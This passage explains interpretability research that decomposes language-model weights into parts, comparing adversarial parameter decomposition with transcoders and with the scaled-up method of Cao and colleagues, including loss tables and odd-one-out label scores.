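All these circuits belong to the fine-tuned model. Draye and colleagues say that the training lets a model reorganise its connections, so the original may have reached the same answers differently. In a toy example, they trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on open connections and one without. Both learned to add correctly, but an explanation of the penalised model would be wrong for the other. The penalised model attended to the digits it was adding and then to the carry when it needed one, while the other spread information over all the tokens.

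A retrofit therefore explains the deployed model only if the developer deploys the retrofitted version. Retrofitting is much more practical than pretraining again, since Draye and colleagues needed only adapters for OLMo. But if the developer later fine-tunes the model without the sparsity penalty, the simpler structure might not last.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a finished model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts without changing the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) credits the approach to Braun and colleagues (2025), who introduced an attribution-based version, and lists three aims. The parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be simple.

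Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the most developed version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They write each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, *v*, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, *u*. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent features in superposition. Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the parts, and training pushes it toward zero.

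A separate network uses the model's activations to assign each part an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. A part with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, one with an importance of 0.3 can run at any strength from 30% to 100%, and one with an importance of 0 can be removed. Δ always has an importance of 0. If the importances are right, the model's predictions should barely change under any choice of permitted strengths. Training penalises changes in the predictions and high importances. It also penalises parts that are important on many tokens, because a single part can otherwise perform two unrelated functions.

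### Why remove parts at random or adversarially?

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed. Removing them all together is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one part raises the logit for "goal" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would move the logit by 3.

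Nobody can check every combination, so the stochastic method tests random ones. Random tests can still miss a lot of cancellation between parts. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unimportant parts, of which 50 raise a logit by 0.1 and 50 lower it by 0.1. Removing each part with 50% probability typically changes the logit by about 0.5, but removing only the 50 that raise it lowers the logit by 5. VPD keeps the random tests and adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the permitted strengths that change the predictions most.

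In the post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says the adversarial tests seemed important for identifying which parts mattered in their attribution graphs. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. The pruned circuit for a nonsense task, described earlier, is one example.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into parts, about 10,000 of which are ever used. An average of 205 matter at each token. The table shows the model's loss with Δ removed, and the last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

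| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| All the parts, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together are almost equivalent to the original. The short explanation uses only the important parts and describes a noticeably weaker model. GPT-4 with a single SAE inserted scored 10% by the same measure, so 12% for a decomposition of nearly the whole network is respectable, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

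The decomposition also fails against a more persistent adversary. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, and that an adversary with enough freedom could probably break even a correct decomposition by adding up many tiny effects. But this leaves no agreed point at which a decomposition is robust enough.

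The team also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, though VPD still performed better when the test conditions differed from those in training. The labels for VPD's parts were about as good as those for transcoder features. VPD's clearer benefit is that it applies to attention as well as MLPs, and it found parts that operate across several attention heads.

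### Larger models

Parameter decomposition has only recently moved beyond toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers and found parts of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. VPD's developers later wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

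Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise. They tested VPD on one matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model four passages that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen 3 8B, while Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. They had an interest in the result, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not use VPD on one matrix at a time, but scores this close to chance are a reason for caution about applying VPD to larger models.

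Their method uses a shared sparse encoder, much like an SAE's, to decide which parts are active. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's predictions, so the training signal doesn't pass through all the later layers. They used it to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. This appears to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed throughout. For Gemma and Qwen, they decomposed only the one matrix.

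To reach this scale, Cao and colleagues dropped two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that removing unimportant parts preserve the output. In their tests, adding these requirements to similar methods had mixed or harmful effects. But without them, the parts only have to match what a matrix does on the training text, so they could differ from it on unusual inputs. This makes the method close to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their approach. A transcoder fitted to the same Qwen matrix scored 60%, slightly above their method.

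### Does parameter decomposition explain the deployed model?

VPD has the strongest claim of these methods to describe the deployed model, because its parts and Δ add up exactly to the model's weights. But the exact sum proves little on its own, as with Steerling's logits, because Δ absorbs any error. The evidence has to come from removing parts, and those tests only partly support the decomposition. They also depend on a separate trained network to identify which parts are important, and that network could be wrong.

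Researchers can at least test such claims on the real weights. Subtracting a part from a matrix gives an ordinary model that runs without a dictionary or an adapter, and Bushnaq and colleagues used this access to rewrite by hand how their small model predicts emotions. Cao and colleagues also edit the real model, although their parts don't have to add up to the original weights. When they deleted the parts of Qwen most closely connected to a chosen SAE feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random parts. Deleting VPD's parts did no better than chance.
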